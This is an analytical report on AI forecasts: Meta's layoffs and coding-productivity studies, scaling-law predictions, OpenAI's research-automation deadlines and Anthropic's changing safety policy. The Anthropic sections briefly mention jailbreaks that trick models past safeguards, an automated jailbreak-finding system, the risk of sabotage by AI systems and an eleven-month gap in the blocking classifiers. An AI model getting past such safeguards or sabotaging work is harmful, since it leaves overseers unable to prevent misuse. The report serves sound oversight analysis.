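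Reviewing became the bottleneck, as the number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, leaving each reviewer with about twice as many. The company coped mainly by automating reviews. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a more thorough human review, one that included a written comment, fell from 39% to 21%. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, so a sudden collapse in quality is unlikely, but that measure wouldn't capture slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

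So "2×" was achievable, but under conditions that the figure omits. The company set no limit on spending on AI tools, and its monthly Claude Code bill rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. It had a lot of new code, and adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, compared with a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. It also accepted much less human review. He et al. regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

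Meta had four months between the January retreat and the first layoffs. Some of its engineers had used AI tools for longer than that, but Facebook dates from 2004, so Meta presumably also has plenty of the kind of old code where the gains were small.

### From code to released software

A merged code change may still have no value to a customer. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked work beyond the merge, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and records of their AI use. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier, because many current developers who appear not to use AI may be using it privately.

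In the study, commits (saved bundles of code changes) rose by 40% when developers used tools that complete code as they type, by 140% when they also had agents working alongside them, and by 180% when they added agents that work alone. Releases of finished software rose by only 30%.

The table gives the combined effect of all three kinds of tool. The last column, calculated for this report, shows the share of staff a company could apparently lose while producing the same amount, if everyone who stayed achieved the measured gain.

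| What is counted | Output after adoption | Cut it appears to justify |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times | 94% |
| Files changed | 3.9 times | 74% |
| Commits | 2.8 times | 64% |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times | 60% |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times | 33% |
| Releases | 1.3 times | 23% |

The same people with the same tools appear to justify a cut of between 23% and 94%, depending on what the planner counts. Counting pull requests gives 60%, the same cut as in Meta's most drastic scenarios, although nothing suggests that Meta arrived at its figure this way.

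Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking effect to human bottlenecks. More code is of limited use unless people also review it, combine it and launch it. They express this as an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, neither can replace the other at all. Their estimate is 0.25, which is low. In the simplest model with that elasticity, where code has a weight of 40% and both inputs start at 1:

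output = (0.4 × code⁻³ + 0.6 × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code then raises output by 15%, and unlimited code raises it by 19%. Both gains are smaller than the 25% in the earlier example because the developers there spent the hours they saved on the rest of the project. The 25% gain therefore depends on people being able to switch from writing code to whatever is holding up the release.

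The gains shrank again when the software reached the public. On four large app marketplaces, developers launched moderately more new apps, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise. The new apps may have been poor, or users may need longer to find them.

Most of this evidence comes from public projects and leaves out software that companies write for their own use, so it might be a poor guide to a business like Meta. But Meta's figures of 220% and 36% show much the same pattern, so the pattern is less likely to be peculiar to GitHub.

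### What went wrong at Meta

Zuckerberg's remark that agents hadn't accelerated as expected shows that Meta's plan assumed they would, but not whether anyone wrote this down as a condition or how likely they thought it was. Meta planned in waves and scenarios, which suggests some awareness of the uncertainty. The company also told Reuters that "it was never assumed" it would carry out every scenario, though it said so after the plan had become an embarrassment. IBTimes UK's *Mark Zuckerberg Replaced 10% of Staff With AI* reports that Susan Li, the chief financial officer, has acknowledged that Meta doesn't yet know the best size for an AI-driven workforce. The article's headline presents an expectation about agents as something that has already happened.

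The case that executives ignored a condition is somewhat stronger for May, when they went ahead after employees had reported problems in March and April. It is unknown whether those reports reached Zuckerberg. The reports were also about reliability, and an executive might reasonably have thought the faults could be fixed within months.

The forecast was at least too early, by Zuckerberg's account. He blamed the pace of agent development, but that may be only part of the reason. Coding agents did improve in 2026, judging by OpenAI's estimates of how many research tasks its agents finished alone, and Meta's agents certainly wrote a great deal of code. The weaker assumption seems to have been that more code would bring a similar increase in finished products. If so, faster agents won't produce the promised benefits unless Meta also speeds up the work that follows coding.

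The cuts also had a purpose that didn't depend on agents. A Reuters report in The Straits Times describes the restructuring as partly a way to fund AI infrastructure, and Meta included cost cutting among the aims of Project OT. Zuckerberg had said the company had two main cost centres, compute and people. On 29 April, three weeks before the layoffs, Meta raised its 2026 capital spending forecast by $10 billion, to between $125 billion and $145 billion.

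The 8,000 job cuts Meta made could not have paid for a good part of the increase, because each would have had to save $1.25 million to cover just that $10 billion within a year. The larger plan, a cut of 25% or about 20,000 jobs, could have done so. It would have needed to save $500,000 per job, which is far more plausible for a company with highly paid engineers.

But Meta dropped the larger plan and kept spending. By October it had raised the bottom of its spending range to $135 billion. If the layoffs had been mainly a way to pay for chips, Meta would have had as much reason to make them in November as in May. The most likely explanation is that the forecast was too optimistic about timing, and executives found it easier to act on because the cuts would save money in any case. Companies may also tend to choose their most optimistic plans, though Paul's account doesn't show that Meta did.

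### The case for acting early

Zuckerberg's advisers had a point about the risk of moving too slowly. Reorganising a company takes time, and tools that improve within months can make a cautious plan obsolete before the company carries it out. The strongest support comes from He and colleagues, who found that most of the gain depended on accumulated use. If a company waits for proof before its engineers start using the tools, they will still need months of practice afterwards, while a competitor that started earlier will already have the benefit.

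This is a good argument for buying the tools, training people and trying out small teams based on a forecast, but a weaker one for layoffs. The 246 developers who stayed active throughout the study raised their average output by 2.3 times, and an engineer who leaves takes that experience with them.

A mistaken layoff is also expensive. Suppose that cutting a job six months early saves six months' pay if the AI agents arrive on time. If they don't, the lost work, disruption and rehiring leave the company worse off by twelve months' pay, even after counting the saved wages. The early cut then makes sense only if the company is more than two-thirds sure of the forecast. If the forecast has no stated probability, nobody can tell whether it meets that threshold.

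Klarna, a Swedish payments company, gave its customer service to a chatbot, then hired people again in 2025. Clubic's *Project OT* reports that its chief executive admitted he had underestimated what the company stood to lose. Moving employees is easier to reverse than dismissing them. Clubic reports that some engineers Meta had transferred against their will were able to return to their old teams.

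Shopify, which makes software for online shops, took a less risky approach. In 2025, its chief executive told staff to show that AI couldn't do a job before asking to hire someone for it. The rule can still leave a team short of people, but it depends on what AI can do now, and a manager who misjudges that can fill the vacancy later without having to win back former employees.

Meta kept some of this flexibility by leaving the bigger cuts until November. Zuckerberg's assurance about company-wide layoffs covers only 2026, so the company could resume them in 2027. By then, if it still tracks both measures, it will have another half-year of data on whether its output of features is catching up with its output of code.

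## Scaling-law forecasts and the compute committed on them

Meta's executives were guessing how fast AI agents would improve, but researchers can forecast one narrow kind of improvement more reliably. They train a series of small models, measure how the error falls as compute grows, and extend the curve to a run that costs thousands of times more. The fitted curve, called a scaling law, matters for budgets because a laboratory can usually afford to train its largest model only once.

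### Predicting a large run from small ones

A common form of the law is

L(C) = aC^(−b) + c

L is the model's error at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), which researchers call the loss. C is the training compute. The constant c is the error that no amount of compute can remove, since nobody can predict perfectly what a person will write next. The constant b determines how quickly the rest of the error shrinks as compute grows. Researchers find a, b and c by fitting the curve to small training runs.

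Suppose the irreducible error c is 1.7 and a small run has an error of 2.7, so that 1.0 is removable. If the exponent b is 0.1, ten times the compute cuts the removable part to 0.79, and 10,000 times the compute cuts it to 0.40. Each doubling of compute removes about 7% of the removable error that remains. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent overview, similarly puts the gain from doubling a model's size or its data at a few per cent.

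Extending the curve is safe only if the large run uses the same kind of data and the same training method as the small ones. Researchers must also have tuned the small models properly, because a few badly trained ones will change the slope of the whole line. And the trend has to continue beyond the tested range. Even then, the forecast is of error at predicting text, rather than performance on the tasks customers pay for.

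### The model sizes that Kaplan's law recommended

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used experiments at OpenAI to work out how to divide a training budget between a larger model and more text. Training compute, C, is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens (parameters are the numbers a model learns), so doubling the model's size halves the text it can be trained on with the same compute. They concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of text only as C^0.27.

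*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports results from over 400 models trained at DeepMind that contradict Kaplan's law. Its three methods found that the best model size grows as compute raised to a power of 0.46 to 0.50, so model size and the amount of training text should grow at about the same rate. Under Kaplan's law, a developer with 100 times the compute should train a model 29 times larger on 3.5 times as much text. With an exponent of 0.5, both should grow tenfold.

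DeepMind tested this by training a smaller model, Chinchilla, on much more text with the same amount of compute it had used for Gopher, one of its largest models.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| Average score on BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |

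Chinchilla also needed less compute each time it was used, because it was a quarter of Gopher's size. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and DeepMind also changed the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. But the gap in performance is large, and the prediction was made before the test. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model as big as Gopher was the right choice only for a laboratory with 17 times as much compute as Gopher's training used. By the same estimates, Megatron-Turing NLG, which had 530 billion parameters but was trained on only 270 billion tokens, would have needed about 60 times Gopher's training compute to justify its size.

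The corrected law also has weaknesses. One of the three methods put the exponent between 0.454 and 0.455, an implausibly narrow range that lies outside the ranges from the other two. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, challenges the reported confidence intervals. The law also finds the best model for a fixed training budget, ignoring the cost of serving users. A company that expects millions of users has good reason to train a smaller model for longer than the law's optimum, and many developers now do.

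### Why the first exponent was too high

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, traced the error by reproducing Kaplan's result and then correcting the experiment step by step. They analysed over 900 training runs, on models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. The table gives their results on one of two datasets; the pattern on the other was much the same.

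| Experiment | Exponent for model size | Growth in model size for 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's method, approximately recreated | 0.84 | 47 times |
| Counting the final layer's compute | 0.71 | 26 times |
| Shortening the warm-up as well | 0.60 | 16 times |
| Matching the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 14 times |
| Tuning the optimiser for each model size, without decay | 0.50 | 10 times |

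The table starts above 0.73 because Kaplan's raw exponent was 0.88. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their batches (the amount of text a model processes before each adjustment) were too large for small models, so they lowered the exponent to compensate.

They had also left the model's final layer out of their compute count. This made little difference for large models, but the final layer accounted for roughly 90% of the compute in the smallest ones, so small models seemed to need far less compute than they did.

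The warm-up is the opening stretch of training, when the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) rises gradually. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model the same warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens, so small models needed more training text than was ideal to complete it. This made the best amount of text look large at small compute budgets. It then seemed to grow slowly as budgets grew, which made extra parameters look like the better use of extra compute.

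Hoffmann and colleagues had mainly blamed how the learning rate falls later in training. Porian and colleagues found that this barely affects the exponent, although it does lower the error. DeepMind had corrected the forecast without finding most of what was wrong with it. (Porian and colleagues' own runs were about as large as Kaplan's and much smaller than Hoffmann's, so they explain the original mistake better than they confirm the law at large scale.)

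Each of these faults is worst in small models and fades as models grow, which is a problem for a method that uses small models to predict large ones. In Porian and colleagues' recreation, undercounting the compute made the models look too efficient and poor tuning made them look too inefficient. The two mistakes almost cancelled out in the forecast of error, so a laboratory could have found that forecast accurate and still built a model of the wrong size.

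### What the laboratories knew when they chose model sizes

In an appendix headed "Caveats", Kaplan and colleagues wrote that without a theory behind the laws "it's difficult to determine in what circumstances they can be trusted". They also admitted that they hadn't tried higher learning rates on runs they stopped early, which were the runs their law recommended.

In its main text, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* also warns that the law should break down at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, give or take a factor of ten. (One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day.) Beyond that point, the law would predict a lower error than the small amount of text it recommended could support. That scale seemed remote in 2020, when the paper's largest model had 1.5 billion parameters. But within two years, laboratories were training models in the range where the paper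 expected the law to fail. Gopher took about 6,700 petaflop/s-days, and Megatron-Turing NLG's size and training data imply about 9,900. With hindsight, the contradiction also pointed towards the flaw in the law, which was that it recommended adding too little text.

According to Porian and colleagues, Kaplan's scaling law influenced the size of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, and of several later models. OpenAI must have known of the law's published caveats, because Jared Kaplan and Tom Brown co-wrote both the scaling-law paper and the GPT-3 paper. Other laboratories could read the caveats too. It is harder to know whether the people choosing a model's size gave them any weight.

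The caveats might not have changed their decisions, because none mentions the warm-up or the final layer, and nobody can check a condition they haven't thought of. But a graph in Kaplan's paper shows many of the recommended runs ending before the warm-up did or soon after, a clue that Porian and colleagues pointed out four years later.

The laboratories didn't follow Kaplan and colleagues' formula literally. For Gopher's compute budget, it gives roughly 500 to 800 billion parameters, depending on the batch size, but DeepMind used 280 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues note that many developers trained on about 300 billion tokens, following both Kaplan and GPT-3's set-up, so they were probably imitating GPT-3 as well as applying the scaling law. Kaplan and colleagues had observed that hardware limits usually lead researchers to train smaller models for longer than the theory recommends. If that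 happened here, those limits brought the models closer to the right size.

The problem was therefore mostly that the forecast was wrong. The researchers warned that the laws might not hold elsewhere, but didn't know which details of their experiments the forecast depended on.

### GPT-4's predicted error and its unpredicted abilities

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a more careful forecast. Researchers fitted the formula above to models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, and without using any of its partial results, they very accurately predicted the model's final error on internal code that wasn't in the training data.

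The forecast for GPT-4 depended mainly on training methods behaving predictably at different model sizes. OpenAI developed such methods because extensive tuning of GPT-4 itself wasn't feasible. Kaplan's experiments had lacked that consistency. OpenAI didn't publish GPT-4's size or compute, so outsiders couldn't repeat the calculation.

The researchers also predicted GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from smaller models. They left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. The method needs problems that several smaller models can solve at least occasionally, because otherwise there is no trend to extend. It therefore can't predict whether a larger model will do things that smaller ones can't do at all, which is what an executive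 most wants to know before paying for one.

OpenAI acknowledged that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict." On a task called Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds instead of its result, performance had fallen as models got larger. GPT-4 reversed the trend, so anyone extrapolating from earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

The published forecast of error tested the forecasting method. It can't have been the reason for starting the run, because OpenAI made it after the run had begun. OpenAI may have used similar forecasts to set the budget, but the report doesn't describe that decision.

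### Why lower error doesn't guarantee better performance

Researchers need a second curve to convert predicted error into a predicted test score, and this curve is much less reliable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Performance on 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as error fell. On the other 28, it got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, was too noisy to use or showed no trend.

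The earlier study was Gadre and colleagues' *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. The two conclusions can both be true if the forecast is of an average, since variations on individual tasks may cancel out. But a company that plans to sell a coding agent needs a forecast for coding, which an average over many tasks won't provide.

Small experimental choices also changed the results. Lourie and colleagues compared two training datasets on a question-answering task and found that which one looked better depended on whether they measured error on web text or programming code. Three of the ten tasks they compared across two separate projects showed different trends. On a test of common sense, performance improved steadily in one project but went up and down in the other, which used fewer answer choices.

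Some of this irregularity comes from the studies themselves. One task showed no trend in one project because the models there were too similar in error, but it did show a trend in the other project, where the models varied more. Lourie and colleagues used data from existing studies and think better measurement methods may solve some of the problems. Their 39% therefore describes current practice on those tasks, and a company with its own tests and much larger models might do better.

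*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice test scores to the probability that models assign to the wrong answers. Suppose a model's probability for the right answer rises from 20% to 30%. The model still picks a wrong option if that option now has 35%. To predict the score, researchers would also have to predict how the model divides the rest of its probability among the wrong options.

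Forecasters can avoid the second curve by extrapolating ability directly, as the research organisation METR does with the length of tasks a model can complete. Their forecast then depends on the trend in ability continuing, and they have fewer measurements to judge that trend by.

### OpenAI's deadlines for automating research

OpenAI's most prominent forecasts are about what its AI systems will be able to do. In a livestream on 28 October 2025, the company set a goal of having an AI system at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI completed its conversion to a public benefit corporation the same day, as Bellan (2025) notes in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*.

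MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* quotes Altman's warning in the announcement that "We may totally fail at this goal". The article also reports that the systems were meant to run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. The goal therefore depended on compute, but Altman gave no probability of success with or without the chips.

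The goals soon affected what people worked on. Heaven (2026) reported in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, for MIT Technology Review, that by March 2026 the company was treating the automated researcher as its "North Star" and had organised its work on reasoning models, agents and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) around it. By then, OpenAI was describing the intern as a system that could handle tasks that would take a person a few days. To the company's credit, this standard was public six months before the deadline.

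On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". The company set the goal, chose the measures and judged the result. Its announcement discusses agents' need for help mainly on tasks lasting four to eight hours. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks of this length that agents completed successfully. OpenAI added that agents still needed considerable human steering, especially on more complex tasks.

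That may still be good enough for an intern, whom nobody expects to work unsupervised, and OpenAI's definition includes human direction. But it is little evidence about tasks that take several days, which the definition also covers. The company reported that by mid-August its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work researchers hand to agents, and that the number of researchers agents could replace may be quite different. High-level planning was a minimal share of the agents' output.

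The March 2028 goal requires much more than a better intern, because people still decide what to research and which results to pursue. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, much as software teams spent more of theirs on review after coding sped up. It also calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks ease.

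OpenAI has changed its caveats since it announced the goals. In September 2026, it didn't repeat that it might totally fail, but it said that it would slow or stop work on systems it couldn't adequately safeguard, and that it didn't yet know how to get safely all the way to AI that improves itself. So the company could miss its deadline for safety reasons even if its technical forecast were right.

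### What the $1.4 trillion depended on

The day after the livestream, Altman posted that OpenAI had committed to about 30 gigawatts of computing capacity, at a total cost over the years of about $1.4 trillion. According to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Revenue Is Over $13 Billion and Growing Steeply*, he wrote that the company was comfortable with this because of the growth it expected in model capability and revenue. Here the chief executive directly links a capability forecast to a spending commitment, but the forecast is about capability in general. He didn't say that the commitments depended on having an intern by September 2026 or a researcher by March 2028, and news reports that mention those goals alongside the spending don't establish that either.

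Altman also wanted to build a factory that could add a gigawatt of capacity every week. At the average cost of the existing commitments, about $47 billion a gigawatt, this would cost $2.4 trillion a year, though he hoped to make it far cheaper. He said that going further would require more confidence in future models, revenue, and technological and financial innovation. So he trusted the forecast enough to commit $1.4 trillion but not enough to take the next step, and he didn't say what evidence would change his mind.

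The revenue condition was also demanding. The Verge's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman talked about how it will pay...* reports that Altman expected annualised revenue above $20 billion by the end of 2025 and hundreds of billions by 2030. The commitments averaged $175 billion a year over eight years, nearly nine times the revenue expected at the end of 2025. Altman mentioned consumer devices, robotics and a coming product for businesses as reasons for confidence, but not the automated researcher.

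OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* describes the connection between compute and revenue as a "flywheel" in which compute produces better models, better models attract users, and users bring in revenue. A scaling law supports only the first step, since it can predict that more compute will reduce a model's errors in predicting text, but not how many people will pay for the result. Because compute also depends on revenue, OpenAI may have to cut the compute its research goals need if revenue falls short, and weaker models would then make the revenue harder to recover.

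Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* looked for companies that had grown as fast as OpenAI planned to. Outside the United States, the only standout example it found was TikTok's owner, ByteDance, whose annual revenue rose from $10 billion to $100 billion in five years. On that record alone, Epoch AI thought OpenAI would probably fall short. But OpenAI's revenue had been tripling every year, and it could still reach its target if that growth slowed somewhat.

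## Anthropic's conditional safety commitments from 2023 to 2026

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which addressed the risk that its models might improve faster than the company could make them safe. The policy consisted of if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated measure if a stated capability appears. For example, if a model could help someone produce weapons of mass destruction, Anthropic had to have stronger safeguards in place. If the safeguards weren't ready, the company would "pause the scaling" of its models, delay their release, or both.

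Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In 2023, its models were at ASL-2. ASL-3 added stronger barriers to misuse and better protection against theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy.

### The forecasts behind the promise

The promise to pause would be easy to keep if the safeguards were always ready in time, so it depended on a forecast of when they would be ready. Anthropic didn't estimate how likely this was, but it admitted that the higher safety levels "may sometimes require research or technical breakthroughs". Nobody can schedule a breakthrough, so a pause that waits for one could last for years.

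Anthropic also had to detect when a model was approaching a threshold. It planned to test its models every three months, or whenever their effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold. It also wanted a sixfold buffer, meaning that a model that passed should still be safe with six times the effective compute, so that Anthropic would test again before a model became dangerous. Establishing this buffer requires predicting abilities from scale, which Lourie and colleagues found unreliable for most of the tasks they examined. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and that it couldn't confidently predict one with its techniques. It also reported three other lapses, including a round of tests that finished three days late, and judged that all four posed minimal risk.

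The policy made more sense if rivals and governments followed, and to a large extent they did. GovAI, a research institute for AI governance, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks, which have also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But a rival with its own framework doesn't have to stop when Anthropic does.

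### What the conditions were meant to claim

Each part of the chain needed resources. In 2024, Anthropic's planned security controls for ASL-3 included requiring several people to approve access to model weights, planting fake weights to catch intruders, and sweeping offices for surveillance devices. Such measures need security staff and slow down researchers, who lose direct access to the models they work on.

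According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, the original testing method included using 1% of compute for elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this figure with a general requirement to match the efforts a real attacker would make. It also lengthened the testing interval from three months to six because the shorter deadline had pushed teams to run tests often instead of improving them. The reasons are plausible, but evaluators no longer had a specific figure to cite in budget discussions.

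The promise to pause training would be the most expensive to keep. Going by figures from Josh You and Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's compute cost about $36 million a month in 2023 and about $1.5 billion a month in the first half of 2026. During a pause, the company could use some of the idle training chips to serve customers, but keeping the promise had still become far more expensive.

Anthropic requires its Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, to oversee "the allocation of sufficient resources" to the policy, but doesn't specify an amount. OpenAI set a percentage in its Superalignment pledge but didn't name anyone who had to deliver it.

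### The first use of ASL-3

Anthropic first used ASL-3 in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4, without having established that the model needed it. In *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, the company explained that it had anticipated this situation when it launched its previous model, and had decided to act early so that it could refine the protections before it needed them. This was sensible, because a company that can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold can assume that it has, as long as the safeguards are ready. If they aren't ready, the cautious choice is to pause.

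Eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it used to judge readiness. Previously, the only potential thieves of model weights that ASL-3 excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2, dated 14 May 2025, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Sophisticated insiders could include employees with access to systems that process model weights, and Anthropic didn't say how many employees had that access.

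The company called this a minor revision. It argued that the main danger at ASL-3 was large numbers of people getting unfiltered answers about weapons, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of tricking a model past its safeguards) than through theft. It also argued that few employees could carry out such a theft. Both arguments may well be right, but they applied equally in 2024. Because Anthropic made the change days before it had to meet the standard, outsiders can't tell whether it dropped a needless requirement or one it was about to miss.

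An earlier amendment, in March 2025, removed a different deadline. Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It withdrew that promise, arguing that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels. The journalist Garrison Lovely treated the withdrawal as a possible broken promise in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* (2025).

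Anthropic kept the commitment to pause through these changes. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

### Version 3.0 and the duty to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its entire *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 3.0 separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

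Anthropic's own plans differ greatly in places from what it recommends to developers in general. For models that could help expert teams develop new chemical or biological weapons, it recommends security roughly equal to the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a research institute. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and advise policymakers about them.

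Anthropic still has a duty to delay, but that duty now depends on competitors. It applies once Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What the policy requires |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
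| Strong evidence that all those with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No duty to delay |
| The evidence is unclear | Anthropic uses its best judgement |

The original promise covered all four situations. The situation in the second row is also harder to reach than it looks. If five competitors were close and each had an independent 80% chance of being able to make the argument, there would be a 33% chance that all five could. Even if all five could, Anthropic would need strong evidence of it.

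In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances, and the current text adds that it "would strongly consider" doing so. This keeps the option but doesn't bind anyone. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he also argued for slowing down and wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. (Dario Amodei is the company's chief executive.)

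Several of Anthropic's duties still apply whatever its competitors do. It must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, show the unredacted version to at least 200 employees, protect staff who report violations, and commission a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. It has also promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. Apart from that promise, the unconditional duties mostly concern disclosure.

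### A threshold that is hard to define

The duty to delay also depends on what counts as highly capable. In February, the working definition was a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In April, Anthropic specified that this meant twice the progress in AI capabilities, which is a higher bar than making researchers twice as productive.

Anthropic revised the definition again in July. Suppose AI has been improving at a rate of 2 for years. Slower growth in computing would now reduce the rate to 1, but AI tools keep it at 2. Progress is twice as fast as it would be without the tools, but it doesn't meet the threshold under the July wording because it is no faster than before.

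Anthropic reasons that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady rate might not accelerate. But in this example the company would depend on AI for half its progress, and it would need to trust the systems doing that work. A separate threshold covers the risk of sabotage by AI systems, but the July definition still postpones the point at which the duty to delay can apply. Anthropic has since warned investors that it may imminently reach the threshold.

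In February, the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons covered models that could "significantly help" expert teams cause damage far worse than COVID-19. Since May, a model has had to be able to substitute for scarce human experts, which is harder, but the damage need only be comparable to COVID-19.

### Roadmaps and Risk Reports

Version 3.0 also introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic says these "are not hard commitments", but it grades itself on them and intends them as a "forcing function" to make departments cooperate on work that may conflict with commercial priorities. Anthropic says the original policy had that effect on the ASL-3 protections.

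For some goals, Anthropic also stated its confidence, which few of the forecasts in earlier cases did. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the original wording beside the results. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that by January 2027 it could build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that matched all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. It finished in October 2026. The automated system was tested on eight questions, each against three generations of filters, and equalled or beat the best human entry in all 24 tests. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months.

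Anthropic did less well on another goal, which was to check samples of its training data against Claude's constitution (its published principles for the model's behaviour) and to test thoroughly its arguments that the model is aligned. It had "moderate confidence" that it would manage the data checks by 1 October, and "high confidence" that it would manage the tests, except where they relied on looking inside the model. It retired the goal on 19 October. It had checked its data but stopped doing so routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. It also admitted that it had tested its arguments less extensively than it had intended. Dropping a check that finds nothing new is a reasonable use of staff time, but the shortfall in testing is harder to excuse.

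Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams "as soon as early 2027", and expects to have met most of its safety goals by then. But its broadest security goal, a "strong majority" of a long list of improvements against theft and tampering, has a target date of 1 July 2027, so the capability could arrive months before that work is finished.

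Anthropic must argue in its Risk Reports that its models are safe enough. If it thinks the industry's overall risk is high but goes ahead partly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must say so and explain the comparison. If that argument is a major factor in the decision, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company. Executives can therefore still rely on competitors' actions to justify a decision, but they must state that condition where others can see it.

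The second report, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), lists among its limitations the possibility that models' capabilities might change suddenly with scale. As a security blogger noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it hadn't noticed earlier, in the classifiers that block dangerous requests. These classifiers are central to the ASL-3 protections, so for most of a year Anthropic probably believed it was meeting a condition more fully than it was.

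Outsiders have found weaknesses in the reasoning. METR reviewed the first report's section on automated research, and in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* it concluded that the evidence didn't adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. Part of that evidence was a survey on the use of the models, which METR criticised for its sample size and the framing of its questions. Still, Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wrote that he had been wrong to be sceptical of the reports, because Anthropic was revealing alarming things that it didn't have to disclose. (Zvi Mowshowitz writes the thezvi newsletter and is often critical of the company.)

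### The reasons for the change and the replies

Anthropic's main argument is that risk depends on every developer. If one company pauses and the rest continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the company that paused can do less safety research. The argument holds only if a pause would add more risk in this way than it removes. If Anthropic's models would add two points of risk and its absence would add one, pausing would still reduce risk. The company offers no estimate of either.

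Anthropic also said that a single company may be unable to put some safeguards in place. It cited RAND's view that the highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable states, is "currently not possible". A company that promised to pause until it reached that level would be committing to something close to a permanent halt.

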